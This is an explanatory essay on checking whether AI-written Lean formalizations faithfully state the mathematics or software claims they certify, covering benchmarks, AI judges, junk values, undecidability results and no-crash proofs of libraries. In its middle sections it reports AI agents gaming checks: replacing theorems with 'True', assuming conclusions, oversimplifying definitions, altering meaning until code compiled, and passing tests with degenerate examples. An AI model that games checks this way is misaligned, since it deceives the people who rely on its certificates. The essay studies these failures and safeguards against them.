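In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 statements into Lean without proving them. The statements came from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and complex analysis. Two systems were general language models, five were models specialised in Lean, and one was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could look up definitions and try out its code.

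The textbooks had no official Lean version to compare with, and a statement can have several faithful translations. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning Lean found it well formed, and both judges gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. To test this rule, three people independently reviewed 59 translations by another system. The rule agreed with the majority on 54 of them, made up of 44 of its 46 acceptances and 10 of its 13 rejections, so it was too strict three times and too lenient twice.

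The agent's translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the rule accepted only 57.7%. Reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed 54 as real errors, or 23.8% of all statements. So at least a quarter of the translations that compiled meant something different from the textbook.

One of these errors concerned square matrices. The textbook states that if a nonempty set of matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. The textbook assumes that the matrices have inverses, but the Lean version omits this assumption, and Lean's library assigns zero as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version without containing the identity. The reviewers disagreed about the statement, scoring it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, while the AI judges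 gave it 6 and 10. In another error, a condition about every loop in a region was formalized without using the loop, so it was always true.

Access to Lean helped the agent but also led to many of its errors. Adding only the ability to run code raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number the judges accepted from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled but that the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. The agent kept repairing its code until it compiled, and some repairs changed the meaning. The judges accepted 82.9% of translations from runs of one or two steps and 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps, though harder statements presumably also took longer.

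Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements from each model. It rejected 54 translations that compiled, and Zhang and colleagues had two AI reviewers, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, review them. The reviewers classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge, and some to textbook statements that were themselves false or ambiguous.

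If translators improve and the judge doesn't, a smaller share of the judge's rejections are real errors. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of both good and bad translations, and a system mistranslates 10 of 1,000 statements. The judge rejects 9 of the 10 bad translations, but also 99 of the 990 good ones, so only 9 of its 108 rejections, or about 8%, are real errors. If the system mistranslated 300 statements, about 79% of the rejections would be real errors.

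The result for the newer models is encouraging but incomplete. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. In a test on translations that people had already labelled, the two-stage review missed about one error in six. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. The errors that remain can be hard to spot. In the clearest example, Opus 5.5 wrote a statement meant to count the groups of a given size, but the code compared all of them using the same built-in multiplication, so the count always came out as 1.

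More advanced mathematics is harder to translate into Lean. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collects about 52,000 definitions, theorems, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. The best systems tested translated 9.8% of the statements and 16.7% of the definitions correctly. On about 700 items with the deepest chains of prerequisites, the best system got 2.6% right. The tests used small or open-weight models, so these figures don't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do. The task is difficult because the average item depends on 30 layers of earlier concepts, many of them missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Most translations failed even to compile.

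AI judges are also less accurate on graduate material. Patel and colleagues tested one specialised judge that was right 86% of the time on an earlier benchmark but 75% of the time on graduate-level statements. GPT-5.2, with instructions tuned for the task, reached 80% on statements and 86% on definitions. A reader who relies on such a judge for advanced mathematics can expect it to misjudge about one statement in five.

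### Statements that are hard to find or hard to read

A Lean file may also correctly state a result from a paper that isn't the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's October 2026 release of solutions to open problems contained 722 papers, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of these Lean files don't state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers is about Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is an achievement but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the files covered the main theorems, but a reader who sees a Lean file next to a paper could easily assume that they do.

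Anyone who knows Lean can find that kind of gap by comparing the two statements, but this is much harder when the formal statement depends on definitions that nobody has checked. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its formal statement is a few lines long, but it relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and maintain under human direction. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to no general family. Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and thought the strongest evidence that the formal statement was correct was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

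A successful proof of the classification theorem is good evidence that its definitions describe the right groups. The theorem, as usually stated, is that every finite simple group is on a given list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof of it would exist. But a successful proof doesn't rule out a list that is too broad. If one family were defined so loosely that it included every simple group, the theorem would be true but worthless.

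The same problem affects open questions. Xena mentions a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

A wrong definition also spoils every theorem that uses it, as happened when Meta tried to translate whole textbooks. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* how AI agents turned 26 textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. They counted 2,855 of 4,007 target statements (71.3%) as successfully formalised. Each of these had to pass some mechanical checks and get at least 3 out of 5 from each of three AI judges, who rated its faithfulness, proof and code quality.

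Rammal and colleagues reported that agents cheated, and they gave the agents and their AI reviewers a list of forbidden tricks. An agent might replace a theorem with the statement "True" but keep the theorem's name, or list the conclusion among the assumptions. It might prove only that two spaces have the same dimension when the book constructs an exact correspondence between them. It might also replace a complicated object, such as a manifold (a curved space of any dimension), with something much simpler, which affects everything built on it.

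Lean users soon objected that the safeguards had failed, and *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes several of them. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, and couldn't find one without a fatal error. The only book with that score is *Geometry of Manifolds*, where an oversimplified definition of a manifold would do the most damage. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry project had apparently proved only what was already in Mathlib.

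In the project's defence, Rammal and colleagues asked mathematicians to review the translation of one book, on algebraic combinatorics. The reviewers approved most of it. They found a lemma that assumed a formula it should have proved, and a theorem that the agents had corrected because the book's version was false. However, the AI judges had passed 95% of that book's statements, one of the highest scores among the 26 books, so the review is weak evidence about books where the agents struggled. The complaints don't come from a random sample either. Nobody knows how many of the 2,855 statements are faithful. Meta (2026) later listed work with Lean experts on faithfulness checking as a next step.

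### What the Lean proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up covers

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether their solutions always stay smooth is another of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI announced that they don't. According to OpenAI, its main theorem, which is proved in Lean, is that for every positive viscosity there are smooth initial conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. A second theorem covers flows that are periodic in space. Each theorem matches one of the alternatives in the official description of the problem.

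OpenAI also published a proof written for people, but Bastounis and colleagues compared it with the Lean proof and found that Lean had not checked the written argument. Readers might suppose that it had, because the announcement that Willison quotes says that OpenAI's AI agents reached their solution first and that GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

Their main example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation Nφ = F. Here F is a known function, N measures the rate of change in a fixed direction, and φ is the unknown. The lemma bounds the derivatives of φ using those of F. Let ‖F‖ₖ stand for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order k reaches, ignoring signs. The two versions are:

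- in the paper, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in Lean, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses four extra derivatives of F and the Lean version uses five. The Lean version is weaker because it requires more information about F for the same kind of conclusion.

The difference comes from the method. Both arguments split F into waves and add up a bound for each one, but the bounds shrink with the third power of the frequency in the paper and with the fourth in Lean. Lean has therefore not checked the paper's lemma. The mismatch is no reason to think the lemma is wrong, because in two dimensions any power above 2 gives a finite sum. Bastounis and colleagues give a second example, a bound on the effect of pressure, where the Lean proof reaches a different inequality by a substantially different argument.

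Once the final theorem is fixed, Lean accepts any valid proof of it, and nothing checks that the steps match the original proof. For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a wrong proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the original argument is still wrong.

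The Lean proof therefore supports the claim that solutions can blow up, but not the claim that the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues accept the first claim and explicitly take no position on the second. The Lean proof is still some evidence for the written one, since it shows that the paper's conclusion is true. But a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere can rely on Lean only for the case of five extra derivatives, and somebody still has to referee the paper to check the case of four.

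Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. Their argument uses texts that refer to "the smallest n for which this equation has no solution", where there may be no such n. Like the impossibility theorems in the previous section, this result still allows a translator to handle ordinary statements and decline doubtful ones.

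### Ways to check a statement, and what each one misses

The most direct check is for someone who knows both Lean and the subject to read the final statement and every definition it depends on. They can skip the proof, which is usually much longer. This check can expose errors very quickly. In January 2026, in the Lean community forum thread *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), Tomas Skrivan questioned an existing Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes prize problem. The statement required a solution's lifespan, which the code defined as a finite number, to equal infinity. It also allowed solutions on an empty region of space, where every condition holds automatically. Less than four hours later, Mirek Olšák posted a joke "solution" to the problem, using short proofs that solutions neither last forever nor break down.

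Having experts read the definitions doesn't scale well to 5,600 lines, and experts disagree. In the review of 59 translations described above, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of cases, depending on the pair. It helps to build statements from definitions that many people have already examined. For Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, a team of mathematicians wrote Lean statements of 50 recent theorems from a leading journal, and got many of the new definitions they needed accepted into Mathlib. Even so, they covered only about 20% of the papers the journal had published since 2020.

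Readers who don't know Lean can try back-translation, where an AI system turns the formal statement back into ordinary language. Wang and colleagues point out that this can hide an error. An accurate back-translation of the false Goldbach statement might be "p plus q minus n equals zero", which most readers would take to mean p + q = n. Hiding the original claim from the system doing the back-translation prevents it from copying the expected answer, but wouldn't expose this error. To do that, the back-translation would have to mention that subtraction stops at 0.

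AI judges compare the claim with the Lean code directly and can check thousands of statements, with the error rates given above. Adding a second judge helps less than one might hope. In the study of 227 statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of those that GPT-5.2 accepted. Some of that agreement is because both were right, but Zhang and colleagues warn that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. A human reviewer can also make the same mistake as an AI judge, as when one of each gave full marks to the faulty translation of the set of matrices.

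An equivalence proof avoids such judgements. If a trusted formal version of the claim exists, Lean can check a proof that the new version and the trusted one imply each other. Zhang and colleagues used translations that an expert had confirmed as references, and proved that 113 of 183 other accepted translations were equivalent to them. The remaining 70 were unresolved because the search found no proof in the time allowed. The method also depends on the reference being right. An equivalence proof is only informative if it uses one statement to derive the other, which Zhang and colleagues required. Without that requirement, Lean can prove any two statements equivalent once it has a proof of each, even unrelated ones such as Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 + 2 = 4.

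Without a reference, one can still test a formal statement by trying to prove something it should imply. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, implies that every odd number from 9 up is the sum of three odd primes. Subtracting 3 leaves an even number that is at least 6, and the conjecture splits that into two odd primes. With a faithful formal statement, this takes a few lines to prove. The version with truncated subtraction gives only two primes whose sum is *at most* the number needed, so the argument fails. A poorly chosen consequence, such as "20 is the sum of two odd primes", would miss the error because Lean can prove it from 3 + 17 without the conjecture.

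*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) automates this check. An AI system proposes statements that should follow from the claim and statements that should be enough to prove it, and Lean tests whether the same implications hold for the formal version. The formal version may be too weak if an expected consequence doesn't follow from it, or too strong if a statement that should prove it doesn't. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of claims and Lean statements, the method caught 89.6% of the planted errors, while an AI judge caught 63.3%. The method wrongly flagged 3.0% of the good translations.

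The method checks for the same four types of error that the benchmark contains, so it may do worse on others, though Mohammad and Sheikh report that those types covered 94% of the errors in a pilot sample of real translations. Lean failed to find about 7% of the available proofs within the 30-second limit. The method also can't detect what they call convention drift, where the formal statement follows a different convention from the claim but gives the same result on every test.

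The easiest check is to try examples. Setting a, b and c to 0 exposes the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, and n = 20 exposes the false Goldbach statement. Definitions need examples too. A definition of "prime", for instance, should accept 7 and reject 1 and 9. Whoever supplies a certificate can include such examples as small theorems, so that the reader can read them before the definitions. Examples can't rule out an error that appears only in cases nobody tried. They are also easier to use when Lean can calculate the answer, as it can for (3 + 3) − 20. Many mathematical definitions specify an object without giving a way to calculate it, so there may be nothing to run.

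## Handling definitions that cannot be computed

The definition "h(p) is 1 if the program p halts and 0 if it runs forever" gives h a definite value for every program, but by Turing's theorem no program can calculate all of them. Lean normally requires the author to mark such a definition "noncomputable", which someone reading a certificate could easily mistake for a warning.

### What the label means

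According to Lean's language reference, Lean doesn't compile a function labeled `noncomputable` and can't run it. An author has to add the label if the definition relies on a principle that doesn't provide a way to compute the result. For instance, the definition of h uses the principle that every program either halts or doesn't, which gives no way to tell which. Some harmless definitions also need the label because they use features that Lean doesn't generate code for. The kernel still checks theorems about all of these functions as usual.

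Most theorems about real numbers depend on definitions that cannot be computed. Lean represents a real number by an infinite sequence of fractions that get ever closer to one another, and no program can always tell from such a sequence whether the number is zero. Division has to treat zero differently, so Mathlib's division of real numbers is noncomputable, and so is its square root. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Mathlib uses the axiom of choice, which asserts that objects exist without giving a way to compute them, as freely as most mathematicians do.

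A theorem isn't doubtful just because it uses a definition that can't be computed. Lean can prove that √2 × √2 = 2 without calculating √2. It can also prove that √2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415, because the squares of those numbers are 1.999396 and 2.002225. So a user who needs a value can ask for a proved bound, even if the definition doesn't run.

The label also does not reliably show what programs can calculate. On the forum Lean Zulip (2024), a user defined a function that decides whether a program halts, left off the label, and then proved in Lean that no program computes it. The definition used a helper function that calls itself forever, which Lean can compile but never returns an answer. Mario Carneiro explained in the same thread that the absence of the label means only that the compiler can generate code.

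A noncomputable definition causes trouble when someone needs a value and has no proved bound, or when the object may not exist at all.

### Values that Lean fills in

Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, even where mathematicians leave the function undefined. Mathlib fills these gaps with default values, which Lean users call junk values. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists other examples, where dividing by zero or taking the square root of a negative number gives 0. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) adds that infinite integrals and the derivatives of non-differentiable functions also equal 0.

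A default can even replace a number that doesn't exist, as Bastounis and colleagues show. Take the equation x₁ + x₂ = n, in natural numbers, and let m be the least n for which it has no solution. Then let r = 1/(m + 1) and claim that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Slightly rewritten, their Lean version is:

```
noncomputable def m : ℕ :=
  sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x₁ x₂ : ℕ, x₁ + x₂ ≠ n}

noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (m + 1)

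theorem square_r : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The function sInf returns the least member of a nonempty set of natural numbers, and 0 for an empty set. This set is empty, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation for every n. So m is 0, r is 1, and the theorem reduces to 4 = 4. Lean accepts the proof, although the original text refers to a number that doesn't exist.

The value 0 doesn't reveal the problem. Mathlib has a theorem that sInf of a set is 0 exactly when the set contains 0 or is empty. If the equation were x₁ + x₂ + 1 = n, 0 really would be the least n without a solution, and m and r would have the same values as before.

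This theorem does little harm, since the identity holds for every number. The default value also lacks the property that was supposed to define m. Lean can't prove that x₁ + x₂ = m has no solution, because m is 0 and 0 + 0 = 0. A reader can therefore test such a definition by asking for a proof that m has its defining property. An author can avoid the problem by using Nat.find, another Mathlib function, which returns the least number with a given property but requires a proof that such a number exists.

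Lean's users know about the risk and mostly accept it. On Lean Zulip (2025), Jireh Loreaux defended default values, arguing that they may lead people to misread a statement but never make a proof invalid. Earlier versions of Lean required every division to come with a proof that the denominator isn't zero, which made formulas awkward to rewrite. Another option is a logic with a third truth value, "undefined", but Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, objects that mathematicians would have to give up classical logic. Some statements don't have this problem. Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only addition, powers and inequality, so default values used inside its proof can't change its meaning.

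Loreaux is right about validity, but someone who relies on a certificate worries about misreading the statement. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) describes such a case in AutoIP, an AI-written Lean library about recovering unknown quantities from indirect measurements. One lemma is that if a finite-dimensional space U has a smaller dimension than V, then V contains a nonzero vector at right angles to everything in U. The Lean version measured dimension with a Mathlib function that returns 0 for infinite-dimensional spaces. If V is infinite-dimensional, the condition becomes "the dimension of U is less than 0", which is never true. The Lean lemma was correct, but it left out the case of infinite-dimensional V, which the original covered.

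AutoIP's routine tests would have missed this. For each theorem, a program requires one example that meets the conditions and one that doesn't, and ordinary finite-dimensional spaces supply both. But the tests did expose a textbook theorem whose conditions, as AutoIP had formalised them, only degenerate cases can meet. An AI agent first passed the test with the zero operator on a space that contains only zero, and the problem became clear only after the team required non-trivial examples. AutoIP now aims to define each new function only where it makes sense. This makes proofs longer, but length matters little when AI writes them, which weakens the case for default values.

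### Why no program can find every missing object

In 1900 David Hilbert asked, in his tenth problem, for a procedure to decide whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no such procedure exists, completing the proof in 1970. They showed that for every program P there is a polynomial equation, containing n and some unknowns, that has a solution in natural numbers exactly when P halts on the input n. The equation never needs more than nine unknowns.

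The question "is there an n for which this equation has no solution?" therefore includes the question "is there an input on which P runs forever?" Logicians rank such questions in the arithmetical hierarchy, which counts how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of a condition that a program can check:

- Σ₁ claims have the form "there is a k such that…", as in "there is a step at which P halts on input 5".
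- Π₁ claims have the form "for every k…", as in "P is still running on input 5 after k steps, for every k".
- Σ₂ claims have the form "there is an n such that for every k…", as in "there is an input on which P runs forever".
- Π₂ claims have the form "for every n there is a k such that…", as in "P halts on every input".

A true Σ₁ claim always has a certificate, namely the right k. The other three forms have no such guarantee.

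Suppose an oracle could correctly answer any question about whether a given program halts on a given input. Someone could then ask it, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, whether the equation has a solution. If the equation has no solution for some n, the search finds the least such n. Otherwise, the search never ends. The oracle can't determine which will happen, because it only answers questions about ordinary programs and this search consults the oracle. Turing's argument also works for programs that consult the oracle, so none of them can always tell whether another will halt. Bastounis and colleagues prove that questions about the least n are as hard as any Σ₂ question, so no AI system can answer all of them, even with the oracle's help.

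They also add further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of the least n, which produces questions at every higher level of the hierarchy. On this basis, they call faithful translation by AI "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem that belongs to some fixed level. Their translator must always respond, either with a faithful translation or with a correct verdict that none exists.

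No single program can settle every equation in the family, but a person can often settle a particular one quickly, such as x₁ + x₂ = n. For the hard ones, a translator could write "if such an n exists, then…", or refuse to continue without a proof that n exists. A textbook author who defines the least n with some property should give readers that proof anyway.

The argument is stronger against systems that keep revising a translation until Lean accepts it, because they can stop at the sInf version in easy cases as well as impossible ones. This failure comes from how these systems accept translations, not from the limits of computation.

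Theorems about uncomputable problems can still be certified. *Tiling 3D Space by (Translates of) a Single Polycube is Undecidable* (2026) proves that no program can decide, for every solid made of cubes glued face to face, whether shifted copies of it fill space without gaps or overlaps. Lean has checked the proof.

### Why nobody can certify that a string is random

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A million-character string of alternating 0s and 1s has low complexity, and the 18-character Python program `print("01"*500000)` certifies this. The checker only has to run the program and compare the output with the string.

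*Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes how to improve upper bounds on a string's Kolmogorov complexity. A computer runs all shorter programs for more and more steps and keeps the shortest one that has printed the string. The bound eventually reaches the true complexity, but nobody can tell when, because some shorter programs may still be running.

Lower bounds on complexity are much harder to certify, even though almost all strings are complex. Fewer than 2^5001 programs are at most 5,000 bits long, while there are 2^6000 strings of 6,000 bits, so fewer than one in 2^999 of those strings has a complexity of 5,000 or less. But Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a constant L such that the system can't prove that any specific string has a complexity above L.

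1. Write a program S that goes through the system's proofs one by one. S stops at the first proof that some particular string x has complexity above L, and prints x.
2. Suppose that S is 5,000 bits long, not counting the number L. Take L = 5,100, which needs 13 more bits, for a total of 5,013.
3. If the system contains a proof of the kind that S looks for, S prints x, so the complexity of x is at most 5,013.
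4. The run of S is a finite calculation, which the system can verify. The system therefore proves that the complexity of x is at most 5,013 and also that it is above 5,100, so it is inconsistent.

A consistent system therefore contains no such proof. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that a program can calculate a suitable constant from the system's rules. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) estimates that the constant is below 100,000 for most natural choices of system and language. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, which measures complexity with a version of Lisp, Chaitin's limit for a system of complexity N is N + 4,696. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports Panu Raatikainen's objection to treating the constant as a measure of how much a system can prove, which is that the constant depends strongly on the choice of language. The limit exists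 in every language, so the objection affects only how the number is interpreted.

A claim such as "no simpler rule explains these data" therefore can't have a certificate if a "rule" may be any program and the claimed complexity is above the constant. A certificate is possible for a narrower claim, such as "none of these 1,000 formulas fits the data". Another substitute is a claim about probability. It is easy to prove that 200,000 tosses of a fair coin have a chance below 1 in 2^99999 of producing a result with a complexity of 100,000 or less. But this proof is about coin tossing, so it can't certify that a particular string of results is complex.

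### Ideal predictors, ideal agents and permanent safety

Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, from the 1960s, also considers every program. It assigns each string x a value M(x), the probability that a universal computer fed random bits produces output starting with x. A program of k bits whose output starts with x contributes 2^(−k) to M(x), so shorter programs contribute more. For data from any computable source, the predictions converge to the correct probabilities.

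Certificates can give lower bounds on M(x). If someone finds programs of 3, 5 and 6 bits whose output starts with x, and none is an extension of another, then M(x) is at least 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/64, or 11/64. An upper bound requires knowing that programs still running won't print x later. No sound system can certify every true upper bound on M, because a program could then compute M by searching for upper and lower bounds that are arbitrarily close, and M isn't computable.

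A forecaster needs the probability that the next symbol is 1, which is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Suppose the programs found so far contribute 3/16 to M(x followed by 1) and 1/4 to M(x), which makes the estimate 3/4. If someone finds another 3-bit program that prints x followed by 0, M(x) gains 1/8 and the estimate falls to 1/2. If the next discovery adds 1/8 to both quantities, the estimate rises to 5/8. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, report that neither lower nor upper bounds on these predictions have certificates in general. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right answer, but it can't always determine how close they are.

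AIXI is Marcus Hutter's extension of this idea to agents. It considers every environment that a program can describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses actions to maximize expected reward. The expected reward depends on ratios like the one above, so it is hard to bound in both directions for the same reason. Certificates also can't cover all of AIXI's choices, because AIXI is not computable. If every situation had a sound certificate that some action was best, a program could find it and act as AIXI does.

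Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI's policy isn't computable, with an argument much like Turing's. If a program could carry out the policy, someone could write an environment that runs a copy of that program. The environment gives no reward while the agent does what the copy does, and full reward forever after the agent first deviates. After enough experience, AIXI's expected reward from its own policy falls towards zero. But AIXI has given this environment some weight from the start, so its expected reward from deviating stays above a fixed positive number. Its own policy therefore isn't the best one, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

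If a program can recognise harm within a fixed number of steps, certificates for the claim that an AI system is "safe for every future input" are again one-sided. One harmful input and a record of the run refute the claim. Certificates can therefore show that at least a given number of inputs are harmful, but in general they can't show that none are. Particular systems may still have a proof of safety, such as the earlier filter that replaces every action with 0.

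A small change in wording can affect whether a claim can be certified or refuted. "The system eventually answers every request" is a Π₂ claim, like "P halts on every input", so some true claims of this form have no certificate and some false ones have no checkable refutation. "The system answers every request within a million steps" is Π₁, so a single late answer refutes it. The second claim is also more useful in practice because it gives users an upper limit on the wait.

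### Certifying a computable substitute

The usual remedy is to replace the uncomputable definition with something a program can calculate. The certificate then supports a claim about the substitute, and someone has to show separately how far the substitute is from the original.

AIXI is interesting because it doesn't need to know its environment in advance, but a computable approximation can lose that feature. Suppose an agent knows the probabilities that govern its environment, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's score is their weighted average. Since 0.9^29 is about 0.047, rewards more than 29 steps ahead change the score by less than 0.05. Leike and Hutter use this kind of cut-off to prove that a program can always stay within a chosen distance of the best possible score, but their proof assumes a known environment.

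If the environment is unknown, accepting a small loss doesn't make the agent computable in general. Leike and Hutter construct a version of AIXI for which any policy that always comes within 1/9 of the best score would solve the halting problem. They also find a near-optimal policy that a program can approach in the limit, but to allow an unlimited future they change how the agent values it. The original definition counts only rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and leads to an endless future with no more rewards. The original agent chooses the second action, and the revised agent chooses the first. A proof about either agent could badly mislead someone who had the other in mind.

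Nobody can certify in general how close a computed forecast is to Solomonoff's ideal one, because a proof that the two are within 0.01 of each other would give both an upper and a lower bound on the ideal forecast. A developer can, however, prove that a predictor which starts with equal weights on 1,000 computable models, and shifts weight towards those that predict well, never does much worse than the best of them. If the penalty for giving probability p to what actually happens is log₂(1/p) bits, the predictor's total penalty exceeds the best model's by less than 10 bits, however long the data. The proof is short, but the guarantee is of little use if all 1,000 models predict badly.

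## Specifying what software should do

A mathematical theorem usually exists in words before anyone formalises it, so a reader can compare the two versions. Software often has only its developers' idea of what it should do, some documentation and some tests, and someone has to turn these into a specification before there is anything to prove.

### Three attempts to specify sorting

Suppose an AI system writes a program that sorts lists of whole numbers and attaches a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list has the same property, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

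One repair is to require the output to be as long as the input. A program can still meet this specification without sorting, by replacing every number with 0. Given 3, 1, 3, it returns 0, 0, 0, which is in order and has the right length.

A better repair is to require every number to appear as often in the output as in the input. In Lean, the specification is then:

```
∀ xs : List Nat,
  (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧
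  ∀ n, (sort xs).count n = xs.count n
```

The second line requires that no number in the output comes before a smaller one, and the third requires that each number n appears equally often in the input and the output. For the input 3, 1, 3, the only correct output is 1, 3, 3. Every input has exactly one correct output, because the third line determines which numbers appear and how often, and the second determines their order.

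That is enough for numbers but not for all data. If a program sorts invoices by date, two invoices from the same day can come out in either order, and someone has to decide whether that matters.

The Lean statement above also doesn't restrict how the program works. A program could try every order of the numbers until it found the right one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so at a billion orders a second this could take 77 years. Another program could fill the computer's memory with useless copies of the list. To rule these out, a specification has to limit the steps and memory a program uses.

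Information leaks are harder to exclude. A payroll program could sort salaries correctly and also send them to a stranger. A specification can forbid this by listing everything the program may send or write. But the time a sort takes can also reveal information, such as whether the list was already nearly in order, and you can't detect such a leak from a single run. The specification has to require that an outsider can't distinguish between two runs on different secret data, so its author must decide what an outsider can measure.

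### Turning existing tests into specifications

Few developers write specifications like these, but many write tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that used tests as specifications. Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use.

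The libraries already had fuzz tests. In a fuzz test, a small program called a harness feeds random data to a library, and developers check whether the library crashes. Even years of fuzzing cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The new proofs cover every input smaller than 64 MB, of which there are more than 2^500,000,000.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the method, which has four steps.

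1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. It also inserts checks that stop the program if it uses memory it shouldn't. Without them, a program can read the wrong memory and carry on as if nothing had happened.
2. Software combines the compiled program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes this statement by hand.
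3. Claude writes a proof of the statement in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new statement about the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

Because the statement is about compiled code, users don't have to trust the compiler. Step 4 creates a loophole, since the easiest way to stop a library crashing is to make it do nothing. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, rewarded Claude for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited the patches. If a library needed a patch, the guarantee doesn't cover the unpatched version.

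The project covered 239 harnesses. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. The proof for that program is three times as long as the seL4 proof, although seL4's proof establishes much more than the absence of crashes. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow (a common kind of security hole) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, so fuzzers are unlikely to trigger them.

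The guarantee holds for single-threaded programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time, in the modelled Linux process. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic and Theorem as saying that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different standard C library, so the compiled file on most users' laptops is not the one in the proof.

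### Why "does not crash" is different from "does the right thing"

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, in this project, not crashing means that the program exits normally, with no memory error and no failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code, and the program stops if it is false. Without assertions, the sorting program that always returns an empty list would pass, and so would an image viewer that showed every photo as a black square.

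Some harnesses do contain useful assertions. For example, a harness might compress data, decompress it and check that the result equals the original. A proof that this assertion never fails shows that users get their data back, but a compressor that returned its input unchanged would also pass.

OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. This much stronger result comes closer to showing that the code behaves correctly, and it was possible because people had already agreed on a precise description of what the code should do. But the format allows blocks of uncompressed data, so a program can follow the standard without making files smaller.

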